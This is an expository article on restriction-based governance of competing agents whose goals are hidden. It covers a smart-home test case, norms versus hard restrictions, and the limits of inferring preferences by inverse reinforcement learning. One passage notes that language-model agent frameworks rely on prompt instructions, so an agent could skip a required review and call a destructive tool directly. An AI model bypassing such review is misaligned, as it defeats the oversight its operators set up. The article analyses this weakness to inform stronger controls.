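# Governing competing agents from their observable actions, without knowing what they want

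## What does it mean to govern agents whose goals are hidden?

Many systems have an operator, or governor, that is responsible for the behaviour of the whole but does not control the parts. A stock exchange, for example, has to keep prices orderly while trading firms pursue profit with secret strategies. When the participants' goals are hidden, the governor cannot find out what they want or how they decide. It can still watch what they do, and it has some power to pursue its objective for the whole system by changing what they can do or what they gain by it. This problem belongs to the study of multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with several independent decision-makers in one environment, where an agent is any person, firm or program that chooses actions for its own ends. It also draws on game theory, control engineering and the economics of regulation.

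*Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS* (Pernpeintner, 2021) uses a smart home as its test case. Seven binary variables describe the house: time of day, occupancy, window, blinds, heating, light and alarm. Outside events set the time and occupancy. Several agents share control of the other five, and at each step every agent either flips one of them or does nothing. One agent might be a tenant who likes fresh air and another a program that keeps the room warm, but the governor has no access to this information. Its only objective is to keep the heating off whenever the window is open.

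Oesterle's doctoral thesis, *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), which grew out of this work, follows three agents through five steps in the same house. At the start, the window is shut and the heating is on. The first agent opens the window, which immediately breaks the rule. In the second step, two agents try to move the blinds, but the blinds move only once because a variable flips if at least one agent flips it. The third agent turns the heating off in the third step, the first agent turns it back on in the fourth, and the second agent shuts the window in the last. The window is open while the heating is on in three of the five resulting states, though possibly no agent intended that. As an example of a useful intervention, Oesterle suggests that if the governor had barred the first agent from touching the heating in the fourth step, that agent might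 have shut the window instead.

### The formal setting

A state is a full description of the environment at one time step. Seven two-valued variables give 2⁷ = 128 states. Each agent has six actions, the five flips and the neutral action of doing nothing. A joint action is the list of actions that all agents take at the same step, so three agents have 6³ = 216 joint actions between them. The transition function δ assigns a next state to every pair of state and joint action:

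$$s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, a_t)$$

Agent *i* chooses its part of the joint action using a policy, a rule that gives an action (or probabilities over actions) for each state. The policy may be based on a utility, a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome, but the governor sees neither the policy nor the utility.

The governor has its own cost function, which assigns a number to each state. In the house, the cost is 1 if the window is open and the heating is on, and 0 otherwise. A quarter of the 128 states have cost 1, and the governor wants the system never to enter these forbidden states. Because every cost is 0 or 1, the expected cost of the next step is the probability that the house will then be in a forbidden state.

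This objective can be unrelated to what the agents want. Oesterle's definition also allows the objective to be social welfare, the sum of the agents' utilities. But a governor that cannot see utilities cannot calculate this sum, so in practice it needs an observable substitute, such as total travel time on a road network.

### One cycle of governing

Each time step runs through the same sequence:

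1. The governor looks at the current state and announces which actions it allows each agent. This set of allowed actions is the restriction for that step.
2. All agents choose at the same time, each from its own allowed set.
3. The environment moves to the next state.
4. The governor records what happened and revises its way of choosing restrictions.

The agents may be learning too. In *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, by Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, agents can revise their policies between steps, and the governor detects a revision only if their actions change.

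Because transitions depend on joint actions, it is often unclear which individual action to forbid. If the window is shut and the heating is off, the house enters a forbidden state only if one agent opens the window and another turns on the heating in the same step. Forbidding everyone from taking one of these two actions is enough to prevent that. If the window is shut and the heating is on, opening the window breaks the rule unless another agent turns the heating off in the same step. Bench-Capon explains in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* that rules usually forbid actions, even when their purpose is to avoid a state, because agents do not know which joint action they will be part of. A rule that has to exclude the bad state must therefore forbid every action that could lead there, including some that would have been harmless.

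Bans are also better at keeping the house out of a forbidden state than at getting it out of one. In Pernpeintner's model, no ban can remove the neutral action, so if the window is already open with the heating on, every agent can choose to do nothing and leave it that way.

How much freedom a governor takes away is separate from how well it meets its objective. Pernpeintner aimed to restrict agents as little as possible while keeping the expected cost below a set limit. Oesterle and colleagues measure lost freedom by the degree of restriction, which is the share of an agent's actions that the governor forbids, averaged over the agents. The 2021 paper used the share of joint actions forbidden instead, so figures from the two papers are not comparable. For example, if the governor bars all three agents from touching the window, each agent loses one of its six actions, a degree of restriction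 of about 0.17. But only 5³ = 125 of the 216 joint actions remain, so the older measure gives 0.42, the share forbidden. Where some actions are physically impossible in a given state, Oesterle and colleagues recommend counting only the feasible ones.

### What the governor sees, and three assumptions about the agents

After each cycle the governor knows the state, the agents' joint action and the next state. In the house, for example, it knows who opened the window, under what circumstances and with what result. It does not know the agents' utilities or policies. It also does not know whether an agent would have taken an action that was banned at the time, so every ban also reduces the evidence the governor can collect.

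Discussions of this problem tend to merge three assumptions that are logically separate.

Calling utilities *unknown* means that the governor doesn't know what they are. The governor may still try to estimate them, as in the large body of work on preference elicitation.

The governor is designed not to infer the agents' utilities. Pernpeintner's conference poster for the 2021 paper states the principle that the governor should use only observations of actions and transitions, and should not try to derive the agents' goals from them.

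The condition that the governor *does not assume rationality* concerns what it assumes agents are like. A governor can rely on agents having utilities without estimating those utilities. For example, a governor that puts a charge on heating and waits for consumption to fall is counting on agents preferring to keep their money.

The 2021 paper goes furthest on all three. Its simulated agents followed randomly generated policies, which, as Pernpeintner notes, most likely fit no consistent ranking of the states. The governor still cut the frequency of forbidden states to well below 25 percent, so the method does not need rational agents. The experiment did not test whether the method can handle cunning agents, because the policies were fixed from the start and no agent reacted to a ban or tried to mislead the governor. Yet the paper gives such strategic behaviour as its reason for distrusting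 inferred preferences.

### The means of intervention

According to Oesterle, a governor can change four things in this system: the actions open to agents, the rewards they receive, the way the environment responds, and what agents observe. In the smart home, it could lock the heating control while the window is open, or charge an agent for heating the room during that time. It could change how the environment responds by fitting the window frame with a contact that cuts off the radiator when the window opens. Or it could put a warning light next to the thermostat and let the agents decide what to do.

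Oesterle seems too dismissive in treating changes to the environment and to information as somewhat artificial, with very little application in real systems. Window contacts of this sort are ordinary household equipment, and road authorities both rebuild junctions and publish delays. The 2021 paper had a more specific reason for leaving the environment alone. Its transition function represents the laws of nature and its governor represents the legislature, and the paper kept those roles separate.

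Oesterle argues that payments work only if agents respond to rewards in roughly comparable ways and the governor has enough money to keep raising the payments until behaviour changes. A ban requires neither condition, but the governor must physically control the channel through which agents act. Oesterle and colleagues point to digital platforms, where the agents are programs and every action is a message that the platform can refuse.

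### Restrictions and norms

The legislature in Pernpeintner's comparison is unusually powerful because nobody can break its laws. A restriction in this sense makes an action unavailable, unlike a norm, which agents can break, usually at the risk of a sanction.

Bench-Capon illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Two machine gunners must hold up an enemy advance, and each would rather run. The army can chain them to their guns, shoot deserters, or train soldiers to value honour above survival. In a diagram of states and transitions, only chaining is a restriction, because it deletes some of the transitions. Shooting deserters leaves the transitions in place but adds new states and another agent who carries out the punishment. Training leaves the states and transitions as they were and changes how the gunners value them.

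Norms can fail in ways that restrictions cannot. Some library users treat the fine for a late book as a fee and happily pay it, and drivers exceed speed limits where they expect nobody to catch them. The problem is worse for a governor that does not know agents' utilities, because it cannot tell in advance which agents will consider a fine worth paying. But as Bench-Capon also points out, sometimes there is an overriding reason to violate a rule, and a restriction can prevent agents from acting on it. A tenant who needs to let smoke out of the kitchen should be able to open the window even if the heating is on, but a lock on the window would prevent this unless its designer had planned for smoke.

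Authors use "enforcement" differently. Bench-Capon uses it for making an action impossible. The usual term for making violations impossible is "regimentation", which *Ubi Lex Ibi Poena*, a paper on norms for software agents, contrasts with enforcement.

The distinction between norms and restrictions now matters to developers of AI agents too. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) examines popular software frameworks for running teams of language-model agents and finds that their constraints are mostly instructions in a prompt, such as telling one agent to review another's output. Nothing in the architecture stops an agent from skipping the review and calling a destructive tool directly. Such an instruction is a norm, often without a sanction, whereas a check that refuses the tool call is a restriction.

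### What the original model takes for granted

Pernpeintner's first model assumes little knowledge about the agents but a great deal about everything else. The governor sees the complete state and every action, and knows which agent took it. Enforcement is perfect, so an agent chooses a forbidden action with probability zero. The first algorithm also relies on known transitions. It estimates the probability of each joint action from past counts, then uses the state each one leads to to calculate the expected cost. In the house this is trivial, since everyone knows what flipping a switch does. In a financial market, predicting the effect of a set of orders would be much of the difficulty.

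According to the poster, the set of agents also has to stay fixed, because the governor keeps a separate tally for each one. The governor must store the entire history and recompute its restrictions from scratch at every step. Oesterle and colleagues later removed the need for a known transition function by having the governor learn from the results of its own restrictions, but their governor still sees the whole state and their agents still cannot disobey.

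### Origins

The idea of coordinating independent programs by limiting their actions is about three decades older than Pernpeintner's paper. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1992) introduced "social laws" in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies*. Their longer paper, *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995), mentions a plan to fill a Stanford building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, none of them collide head-on, and no central controller has to step in. A social law pairs an action with a condition on the state under which no agent may take it, which is very close to a restriction in the smart home. But Shoham and Tennenholtz's designer fixes the law before the system starts, assumes that every programmer will obey it, and intends it to let the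 agents reach their own goals. Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that assuming obedience is a weakness, because some laws may be irrational to follow when each agent has a different designer.

A second line of work concerned electronic institutions, which *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues) describes as a computational counterpart to the conventional institutions that coordinate people. Many of these systems made forbidden behaviour impossible. Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) objected that this severely limited the agents' autonomy and proposed enforcing norms more flexibly.

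Pernpeintner at first shared that reluctance, and the 2020 doctoral proposal, *Achieving Emergent Governance in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, explicitly rejects prohibitions. Its governor is an extra player that, in each time step, sees the other agents' actions and then changes the environment in response. One of the proposal's research questions was whether governance can be effective while agents keep full autonomy and, if not, which restrictions would be necessary. By 2021 Pernpeintner had turned to restrictions, and in the 2024 thesis, published under the name Oesterle, they are the governor's only instrument.

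## Why can the governor not read preferences off actions?

Oesterle illustrates the difficulty with a system much smaller than the smart home. It has two states, A and B, and two agents, X and Y, who each choose 0 or 1 at every step. The system starts in A, and an observer sees this:

| Step | X's action | Y's action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | B |

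Suppose X wants the system to stay in A. It does so in the first step. In the second, X expects Y to switch to 1 and switches to 0 to compensate, and the system stays in A again. In the third, X guesses wrong about Y, and the system moves to B. This explanation makes most sense if the system also moves to B when both agents choose 1, which never happens in these three steps. Now suppose X wants B instead. Its first action fails, so it tries the other one, which also fails at first but works when X repeats it. Both explanations fit every step. A similar pair works for Y, so the three steps are compatible with all four combinations of goals.

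A governor that wants to keep the system in A would treat X as an ally if the first story is true and as a threat if the second is. The governor has already seen that the system stays in A when X plays 1 and Y plays 0, so it could allow only those two actions without deciding which story is true. But that would leave the agents no freedom.

### Three ways an action can mislead

Pernpeintner (2021) gives three reasons why an agent's action may not reflect what it wants. The agent may be anticipating its competitors' moves, giving way to a stronger competitor, or trying to mislead the others. The paper only lists these reasons, so the payoffs in the following examples are illustrative.

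Anticipation is the most ordinary of the three. A driver can take a coast road or an inland road, and she prefers the coast road as long as it is quiet:

| | Coast road quiet | Coast road crowded |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the coast road | 10 | 3 |
| She takes the inland road | 6 | 6 |

Suppose a driver values the coast road at 10 when it is quiet and 3 when it is crowded, and the inland road at 6. If she thinks the coast road will be crowded with probability *p*, it is worth 10 − 7*p* to her, so she drives inland whenever *p* is above 4/7. She would switch to the coast road on the first day she expected it to be quiet, but someone who sees her drive inland every morning might conclude that she likes the inland road better and will stay on it whatever happens to the traffic. Traffic counts help only a little, because her choice depends on the traffic she expected, not the actual traffic.

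*What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) gives the general form of this problem, which is that an agent's choices reflect an average over what its rivals do. If the coast road is crowded on 80 percent of days and the driver knows it, the road is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.4 to her on average. Another driver might find the coast dull and value the road at 4.4 in any traffic. The two drivers behave identically as long as the traffic pattern stays the same and neither can tell in advance which days will be quiet.

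Concession involves a particular rival. Two firms choose between a large northern market and a small southern one. In each cell, the weak firm's profit comes first:

| | Strong firm sells in the north | Strong firm sells in the south |
|---|---|---|
| Weak firm sells in the north | −2, 6 | 8, 3 |
| Weak firm sells in the south | 3, 10 | 1, 2 |

The strong firm earns more in the north whatever its rival does. The weak firm would most like to have the north to itself, but it goes south, where it earns 3, because it would lose 2 competing with the strong firm in the north. To an observer, the firms seem to have different tastes and no conflict, because the weak firm avoids the price war that would show otherwise. A regulator who barred the strong firm from the north might expect the market to stand empty, but the weak firm would move in.

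Concession is technically a special case of anticipation, since the weak firm also responds to what it expects. In practice they differ because traffic varies, so a patient observer will eventually see the driver on a quiet day. A dominant firm may never leave, so the observer may never see how the weak firm acts without it.

Deception of rivals takes more planning. A supermarket chain intends to build on the west side of town. A smaller competitor cannot afford its own research, so it bids for whichever site the chain surveys. The chain's profits are:

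| | Rival bids for the east site | Rival bids for the west site |
|---|---|---|
| Survey east, build west | 9 | 3 |
| Survey west, build west | 10 | 4 |

Surveying the wrong site wastes 1, so in each column the honest survey pays more. But the rival follows the surveyors. An honest survey therefore brings the chain 4 and a bluff brings it 9. An onlooker who sees surveyors in the east and infers that the chain wants the east site is making the rival's mistake, and the bluff only pays because the rival makes it. Assuming the opposite of whatever the chain appears to want doesn't work either. If the rival came to expect bluffs and bid for the other site, an honest survey would bring the chain 10. (Agents can also aim a bluff at the governor, which raises further problems.)

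All three agents here have stable preferences and pursue them competently. The observer mistakenly treats each choice as if the agent had made it alone.

### How few constraints one observation gives

Suppose the governor somehow knew that nobody was bluffing and that every agent was responding as well as possible to the others. Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium: a joint action from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. With *n* agents and *k* actions each, an agent's utility in a given state has *k*ⁿ entries, one for each joint action. If the governor sees the agents play the equilibrium *a*\*, it learns this about agent *i*:

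$$u_i(a_i^*, a_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(a_i', a_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for each of the } k-1 \text{ other actions } a_i'$$

Here *a*₋ᵢ\* stands for what the other agents did. In the smart home, which has three agents with six actions each, this gives five inequalities on 216 numbers. The inequalities involve only six of them, so the other 210 could be anything. A constant utility, which describes an agent that doesn't care what happens, satisfies all five inequalities.

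*MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from social behaviour, assumes that agents care only about the state they end up in. Under this assumption, the 216 unknowns become 26, because three agents can reach 26 different next states from any state of the house. But the observations also become less informative. If two agents flip the window and the blinds, the third reaches the same state by flipping the window, flipping the blinds or doing nothing, because duplicate flips count once. The third agent's choice therefore gives three useful comparisons instead of five.

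Freihaut and Ramponi (2024), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much can hide in the unconstrained entries. Their example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. An observer sees both hunt stag. All three of these games fit:

| Hunter 1, hunter 2 | Original game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
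| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the original game, both hunting hare is a second equilibrium, so hunters who end up there will stay there. In the first alternative, stag is always the better choice, so hunters who switch to hare will return to stag without help. In the second, either hunter can switch to hare without loss, but if both switch, the result is a disaster. A governor deciding whether to ban hare hunting would want to know which game the hunters were playing, but it couldn't find out by watching them both hunt stag, no matter how many days it watched.

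### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists call the task of working backwards from behaviour to goals inverse reinforcement learning. "Reward" is their word for the utility that an agent receives at each step. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a single agent that acts optimally, and worked out which reward functions are compatible with its policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A policy π is optimal for the rewards *R* exactly when

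$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

*R* lists the reward in each state, and the matrices *P* give the probabilities of moving between states when the agent follows its policy or takes action *a*. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression (*I* − γ*P*π)⁻¹*R* is the long-run value of following the policy from each state. So the condition means the agent never gains by departing from its policy for one step.

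If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy, and suggest choosing the reward function under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. That gives a definite answer, but the analyst's rule, rather than the evidence, selects it.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh point out that adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what an agent does. The ambiguity that matters comes from comparisons the agent never had to make. Suppose a tenant can set the thermostat to cold, mild or warm and always chooses warm. The governor learns that the tenant finds warm at least as good as the other two, but not how cold and mild compare, which it would need to know if it banned warm.

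Ng and Russell's condition also assumes that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, a rule that turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*) = π, and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who opens the window whenever it is shut may love fresh air and choose well, hate fresh air and reliably choose what they like least, or have no preferences and be acting out of habit.

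Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity does not rule out the strange cases, at least if it means the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. The person who loves fresh air and chooses well takes about as much code to describe as the person who hates it and chooses badly, because the second description only adds two minus signs to the first. The account with no preferences is among the shortest of all. Part of this argument is informal, since it depends on a "reasonable" programming language, and nobody has settled what that means. Still, the point about minus signs seems hard to dispute, and it explains why watching the agent in more environments need not help, because the two descriptions predict the same behaviour in all of them.

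Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer cannot infer what people want from behaviour alone and must add assumptions about their preferences or how they reason. This is a serious problem for a machine meant to act on someone's behalf. It is less serious for a governor, because the observer in their argument already knows the whole policy and can predict every action perfectly, and lacks only knowledge of what the actions are for.

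A milder version of the problem arises even when agents are almost rational. A common model makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(*u*/τ), where *u* is its utility and τ measures how noisy the agent's choices are. If opening the window is worth 2 more than leaving it shut and τ is 1, the agent opens it 88 percent of the time. The agent does so equally often if the difference is 20 and τ is 10. But a charge for opening the window worth 5 units of utility would cut this to about 5 percent in the first case and only to 82 percent in the second. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) shows that the same confusion between noise and scale affects competitive games. The paper removes it by fixing the overall size of the reward parameters beforehand, which is a convention rather than something learned about the agents. A governor with the power to charge agents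 could get evidence about the scale of their utilities by watching how they respond.

### When a game has several equilibria

A single decision-maker may have several optimal policies, but they all have the same value. Freihaut and Ramponi stress that the equilibria of a game can differ in value. In the original Stag Hunt, one equilibrium gives each hunter 3 and the other gives each hunter 1, and the payoffs don't determine which one they will play.

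This makes it hard both to infer utilities from behaviour and to predict behaviour from utilities. When inferring utilities, the problem is that agents can change what they do without changing what they want. Suppose the hunters go after stag together on dry days and hare together on wet days, out of custom. An observer who ignored the weather would see them hunt stag on, say, 70 percent of days and might read this as a moderate preference for stag. According to *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019), an analyst who wants to assume as little as possible about how players select an equilibrium has to allow for arbitrary mixtures of equilibria. This makes many more payoffs compatible with the same record.

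Even a governor that knew the hunters' payoffs exactly couldn't predict whether they would hunt stag or hare tomorrow. Relying on slightly wrong payoffs may be worse. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) warn, citing earlier work by Freihaut and Ramponi, that an equilibrium computed from estimated payoffs can perform arbitrarily badly in the real game.

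Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only reward functions that fit all the equilibria of the true game. This would exclude both alternative Stag Hunts. But the governor sees at most the equilibrium that the agents play, and computing even one equilibrium is intractable in general.

Barbara and colleagues instead try to estimate the whole set of payoffs compatible with the observed play, leaving the user to choose among them. They prove that even this can be impossible. If an agent in equilibrium never uses an action, that action may be far worse than the one it does use. If the agent uses it once in a million steps, the two actions must be equally good, since otherwise the agent would drop the worse one. No realistic number of observations can distinguish these cases, but they give very different sets of payoffs. The set can be learned if agents play every action they use with at least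 some minimum probability, or if the observer asks only for payoffs under which the agents are close to equilibrium.

### What added assumptions can recover

Oesterle correctly concludes that nobody can infer a preference order from such observations with certainty, but certainty is a high standard. Economists routinely estimate firms' costs and consumers' tastes from their choices by adding assumptions. How much they can recover this way varies a great deal.

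**Known rationality.** Freihaut and Ramponi rework the Stag Hunt with hunters who make noisy choices, and assume that the observer knows how noisy each hunter's choices are and that the payoffs are symmetric. One hunter chooses stag 78 percent of the time and the other 89 percent. From these rates, the observer can work out that a hunter gains about 3 by choosing stag over hare when the other hunts stag, and loses about 1 when the other hunts hare. These values exclude both alternatives in the table.

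The observer now knows two differences between payoffs but not the four payoffs themselves. Suppose each hunter got 10 more whenever the other hunted hare. Neither would change its behaviour, because neither controls what the other does. Yet hunting hare together would now give each of them 11, more than the 3 from hunting stag together. In any single-step game, adding an amount that depends only on the others' actions to an agent's utility doesn't affect its choices, so observing them leaves at least *k*ⁿ⁻¹ of the *k*ⁿ numbers undetermined. In the smart home this is 36 out of 216. A governor needs these numbers to maximise the agents' welfare, though not to predict their behaviour.

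This sort of inference can work even when agents are imperfectly rational, as long as the observer knows roughly how imperfect they are. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines the set of possible rewards for an agent whose shortfall from the optimum lies in a known range. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) combines the constraints from several imperfect agents, each with its own allowance for error, and keeps only the rewards that satisfy every constraint.

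**Varied menus.** If the governor removes the thermostat's warm setting, the tenant has to choose between cold and mild, and the governor sees the comparison that was missing. So a ban removes some evidence but also reveals the agent's second choice. Economists call the study of such choices revealed preference. *The Empirical Implications of Rank in Bimatrix Games* (Barman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2013) applies it to two-player games in which the available actions change between observations.

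Sometimes no strict preferences can explain the agents' observed actions. Suppose two firms each choose action 1, and the governor then bars the second firm from action 2. The second firm still plays 1, but the first switches to 2. No strict preference can explain the switch, because the rival's action didn't change. Barman and colleagues have to assume strict preferences because, if agents could be indifferent, payoffs of zero for every outcome would explain any observed actions.

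Recovering an agent's payoffs completely takes far more data. Barman and colleagues describe earlier work by Sprumont, which requires choices from every combination of menus, including those that leave every player but one with a single action. With three agents and six actions each, there are 63³, or about 250,000, combinations in each state. A governor could use fewer observations by holding the other agents' actions fixed, banning an agent's favourite action, seeing what it does instead, and repeating. Five observations would put six actions in order. But the other two agents have 36 combinations of actions, and doing this for each combination takes 180 observations for one agent in one state.

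Even then, Pernpeintner's governor could not complete the procedure, because it can never ban the neutral action, doing nothing. Anything an agent likes less than doing nothing therefore stays unranked. The governor also cannot confine the other agents to any action except doing nothing, so it would have to wait for the remaining 35 combinations to come up without its help.

**Different environments.** Amin and Singh show that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn one optimal agent's rewards up to their scale and an added constant. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch find in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that two environments typically suffice for a single agent with a known level of noise. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland,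 Viano and colleagues give a checkable condition for when two environments suffice, and show that one environment alone leaves one free number for each state. For a single agent alone in the smart home, 128 of 768 numbers would remain free. A suitable second environment reduces these to one, a constant added to every reward.

Rolland and colleagues also found an exception that applies to the smart home. If part of the state changes independently of the agent and everything else, no number of environments is enough to fully recover the agent's preferences. Time of day is one example. An agent may enjoy daytime, but this preference never affects its choices because it cannot change the time of day. The governor cannot change it either, so it does not need to know about the preference.

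These results concern one agent. With several, the observer also needs to see each agent respond to different behaviour by its rivals, and Liu and Lin calculate how much variety this takes. They assume that utilities stay the same throughout, and that the observer knows how heavily agents discount the future and how random influences affect their choices. With *M* states, the minimum number of different rival policies is

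$$\left\lceil \frac{MK-1}{M-1} \right\rceil$$

where *K* measures how many ways the rivals' actions can affect the agent's payoff. In a system as large as the smart home, *M* is 128 and two rivals with six actions each give *K* = 36, so the observer needs at least 37 different policies. It also needs at least two different sets of transition rules. If each rival's effect on the agent simply adds to the other's, *K* falls to 11 and the minimum falls to 12.

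The policies also have to differ enough for their effects to be told apart. Three rivals who choose an action with probabilities 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 count as three policies in the formula, but distinguishing their effects would take an enormous amount of data. A tenfold drop in variation multiplies the data needed by about 100 when an effect depends on one rival, and by about 10,000 when it depends on two rivals jointly.

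Liu and Lin check this on American Airlines and Southwest, using 2,204 quarterly records from 241 routes on which both appear. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the records, so there were few chances to see how American behaves without it. Most payoff differences in their model were identifiable in theory. But among those that depended on the rival, even the easiest to estimate had an uncertainty interval about six times as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data. Narrowing it to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information. A governor is probably better placed than Liu and Lin, because it can force a rival out of a market and observe how the remaining firm behaves.

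**Restrictions on the form of the game.** *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model* (Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, 2013) studies the standard model of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. If a firm's costs can follow any increasing curve, practically every set of prices and outputs fits the model. If each extra unit must cost at least as much as the one before, two observations can be enough to reject the model.

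In one of their examples, two firms first produce 60 and 110 units at a price of 4, and later 50 and 100 units at a price of 10. In the model, a firm's profit on its last unit is proportional to its output, so at the later date the smaller firm earns half as much on its last unit as the larger one. The larger firm earns at most 10, so the smaller earns at most 5, and its 50th unit must cost at least 5. The model assumes that each further unit costs at least as much as the one before, so the 60th unit also cost at least 5. The firm sold that unit for 4, which the model rules out. When Carvajal and colleagues applied their test to oil-producing countries inside and outside OPEC, the data clearly rejected the model. Collusion could explain such a rejection, but so could errors in the recorded quantities.

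A test of this kind can rule out an explanation, but passing it doesn't show what the firms want, because many different cost curves usually fit the same data. *Reinforcement Learning and Nonparametric Detection of Game-Theoretic Equilibrium Play in Social Networks* (2015) extends the idea to groups of agents who jointly behave as if they were maximising a single function, and there too several functions fit equally well.

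An observer can recover more about the players' payoffs under stronger assumptions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the observer can determine the payoffs up to a constant if each player's action contributes separately to them and the observer knows how noisy the players are. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) assumes that payoffs depend on a limited number of parameters, and recovers those parameters if the players try out enough of their actions. Otherwise, the set of parameter values that fit the observed actions is infinite and unbounded.

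Real data also contain mistakes. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) report in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* that a leading family of methods gives degenerate estimates when the observations are noisy or contradict each other. Their alternative selects the utilities that minimize how much the players could have gained by acting differently, and it stayed accurate in a simulated market.

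Several recent papers do not try to find the agents' true utilities. *MA-UITD* looks for one set of rewards that makes the observed actions more likely than the alternatives, without claiming that the agents really value those rewards. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) aims for a reward function that leads an agent to respond to others approximately as its true one would. That is a much more useful target for a governor, which has to know what an agent will do after a ban but does not need to know why.

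## Can counting past actions keep a system out of forbidden states?

A governor can try to predict what agents will do without learning what they want. Pernpeintner's 2021 algorithm uses the simplest prediction, that agents will keep acting as they have so far. The governor counts each agent's past actions in each state and uses the counts to estimate the probability that the next step ends in a forbidden state. It then bans actions until the estimate is low enough.

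### From counts to bans

In the five-step run of the smart home, the house was twice in the same state, with the window open and the heating on. Oesterle's thesis gives the tallies for that state:

| | Nothing | Window | Blinds | Heating | Light | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm divides each count by the number of visits to get a probability. For the next visit, agent 1 has a probability of 1 of moving the blinds, agent 2 has a probability of 1/2 each of choosing the window or the light, and agent 3 has a probability of 1/2 each of choosing the blinds or the light. The algorithm multiplies the agents' probabilities to get the probability of each joint action. Four of the 216 joint actions have a probability of 1/4 each, and the rest have 0.

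It then multiplies each of these probabilities by the cost of the state that would follow. Of the four joint actions, the two in which agent 2 shuts the window have a cost of 0, and the two in which agent 2 switches the light and nobody touches the window or the heating have a cost of 1. The products add up to 0.5, the estimated probability of a violation.

If this sum is above a threshold α, the algorithm calculates a total for each agent's individual actions by adding up all the entries in which that agent takes the action. Agent 1's blinds and agent 2's light total 0.5 each, agent 3's blinds and light total 0.25 each, and agent 2's window totals 0. The algorithm bans the action with the highest total, deletes every entry that contains it and adds up the remaining entries. It repeats this until the sum is no higher than α. It can never ban the action of doing nothing.

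Two actions tie for the highest cost in this example. If the governor bans agent 2 from the light, agent 2's only other recorded action is to shut the window, which solves the problem. If it bans agent 1 from the blinds, all four entries disappear, because agent 1 has never done anything else in this state. The sum then falls to 0 and the algorithm stops. But the blinds have nothing to do with the rule, and agent 2 is as likely as before to leave the window open.

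When the house enters a state for the first time, the algorithm has no counts, so it treats all actions as equally likely. Suppose the window is open and the heating is off. 61 of the 216 joint actions turn the heating on without shutting the window, so the estimated risk is 28 percent. The algorithm bans the three agents from turning on the heating one after another, and the estimated risk falls from 61/216 to 36/216, then to 16/216 and finally to 0. This is a sensible result, and each agent loses only one action in six.

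But a single visit can undo it. Suppose two agents choose the blinds on that visit and the third chooses the light. The governor now gives that joint action a probability of 1 and every other joint action 0, so it bans nothing on the next visit. If the agents actually choose at random, they will break the rule 28 percent of the time. Statisticians often avoid this problem by starting every counter at one, so that no action has an estimated probability of zero. With that change, the estimated risk after the same visit would be 27 percent.

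### What the prediction assumes

One of the two independence assumptions Oesterle states for the algorithm is that banning an action does not change the relative odds of the others. If an agent opens the window half the time, turns on the heating a quarter of the time and otherwise does nothing, then after a ban on opening the window it should turn on the heating half the time and do nothing the other half.

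This is plausible for an agent that acts at random, but not for one with a purpose. If the house had two windows, a tenant barred from the usual one would probably open the other, even if they had never touched it before. The chance estimated from the counts would be zero. Although the algorithm does not infer goals, it assumes that agents have none that would make them replace a banned action with a similar one.

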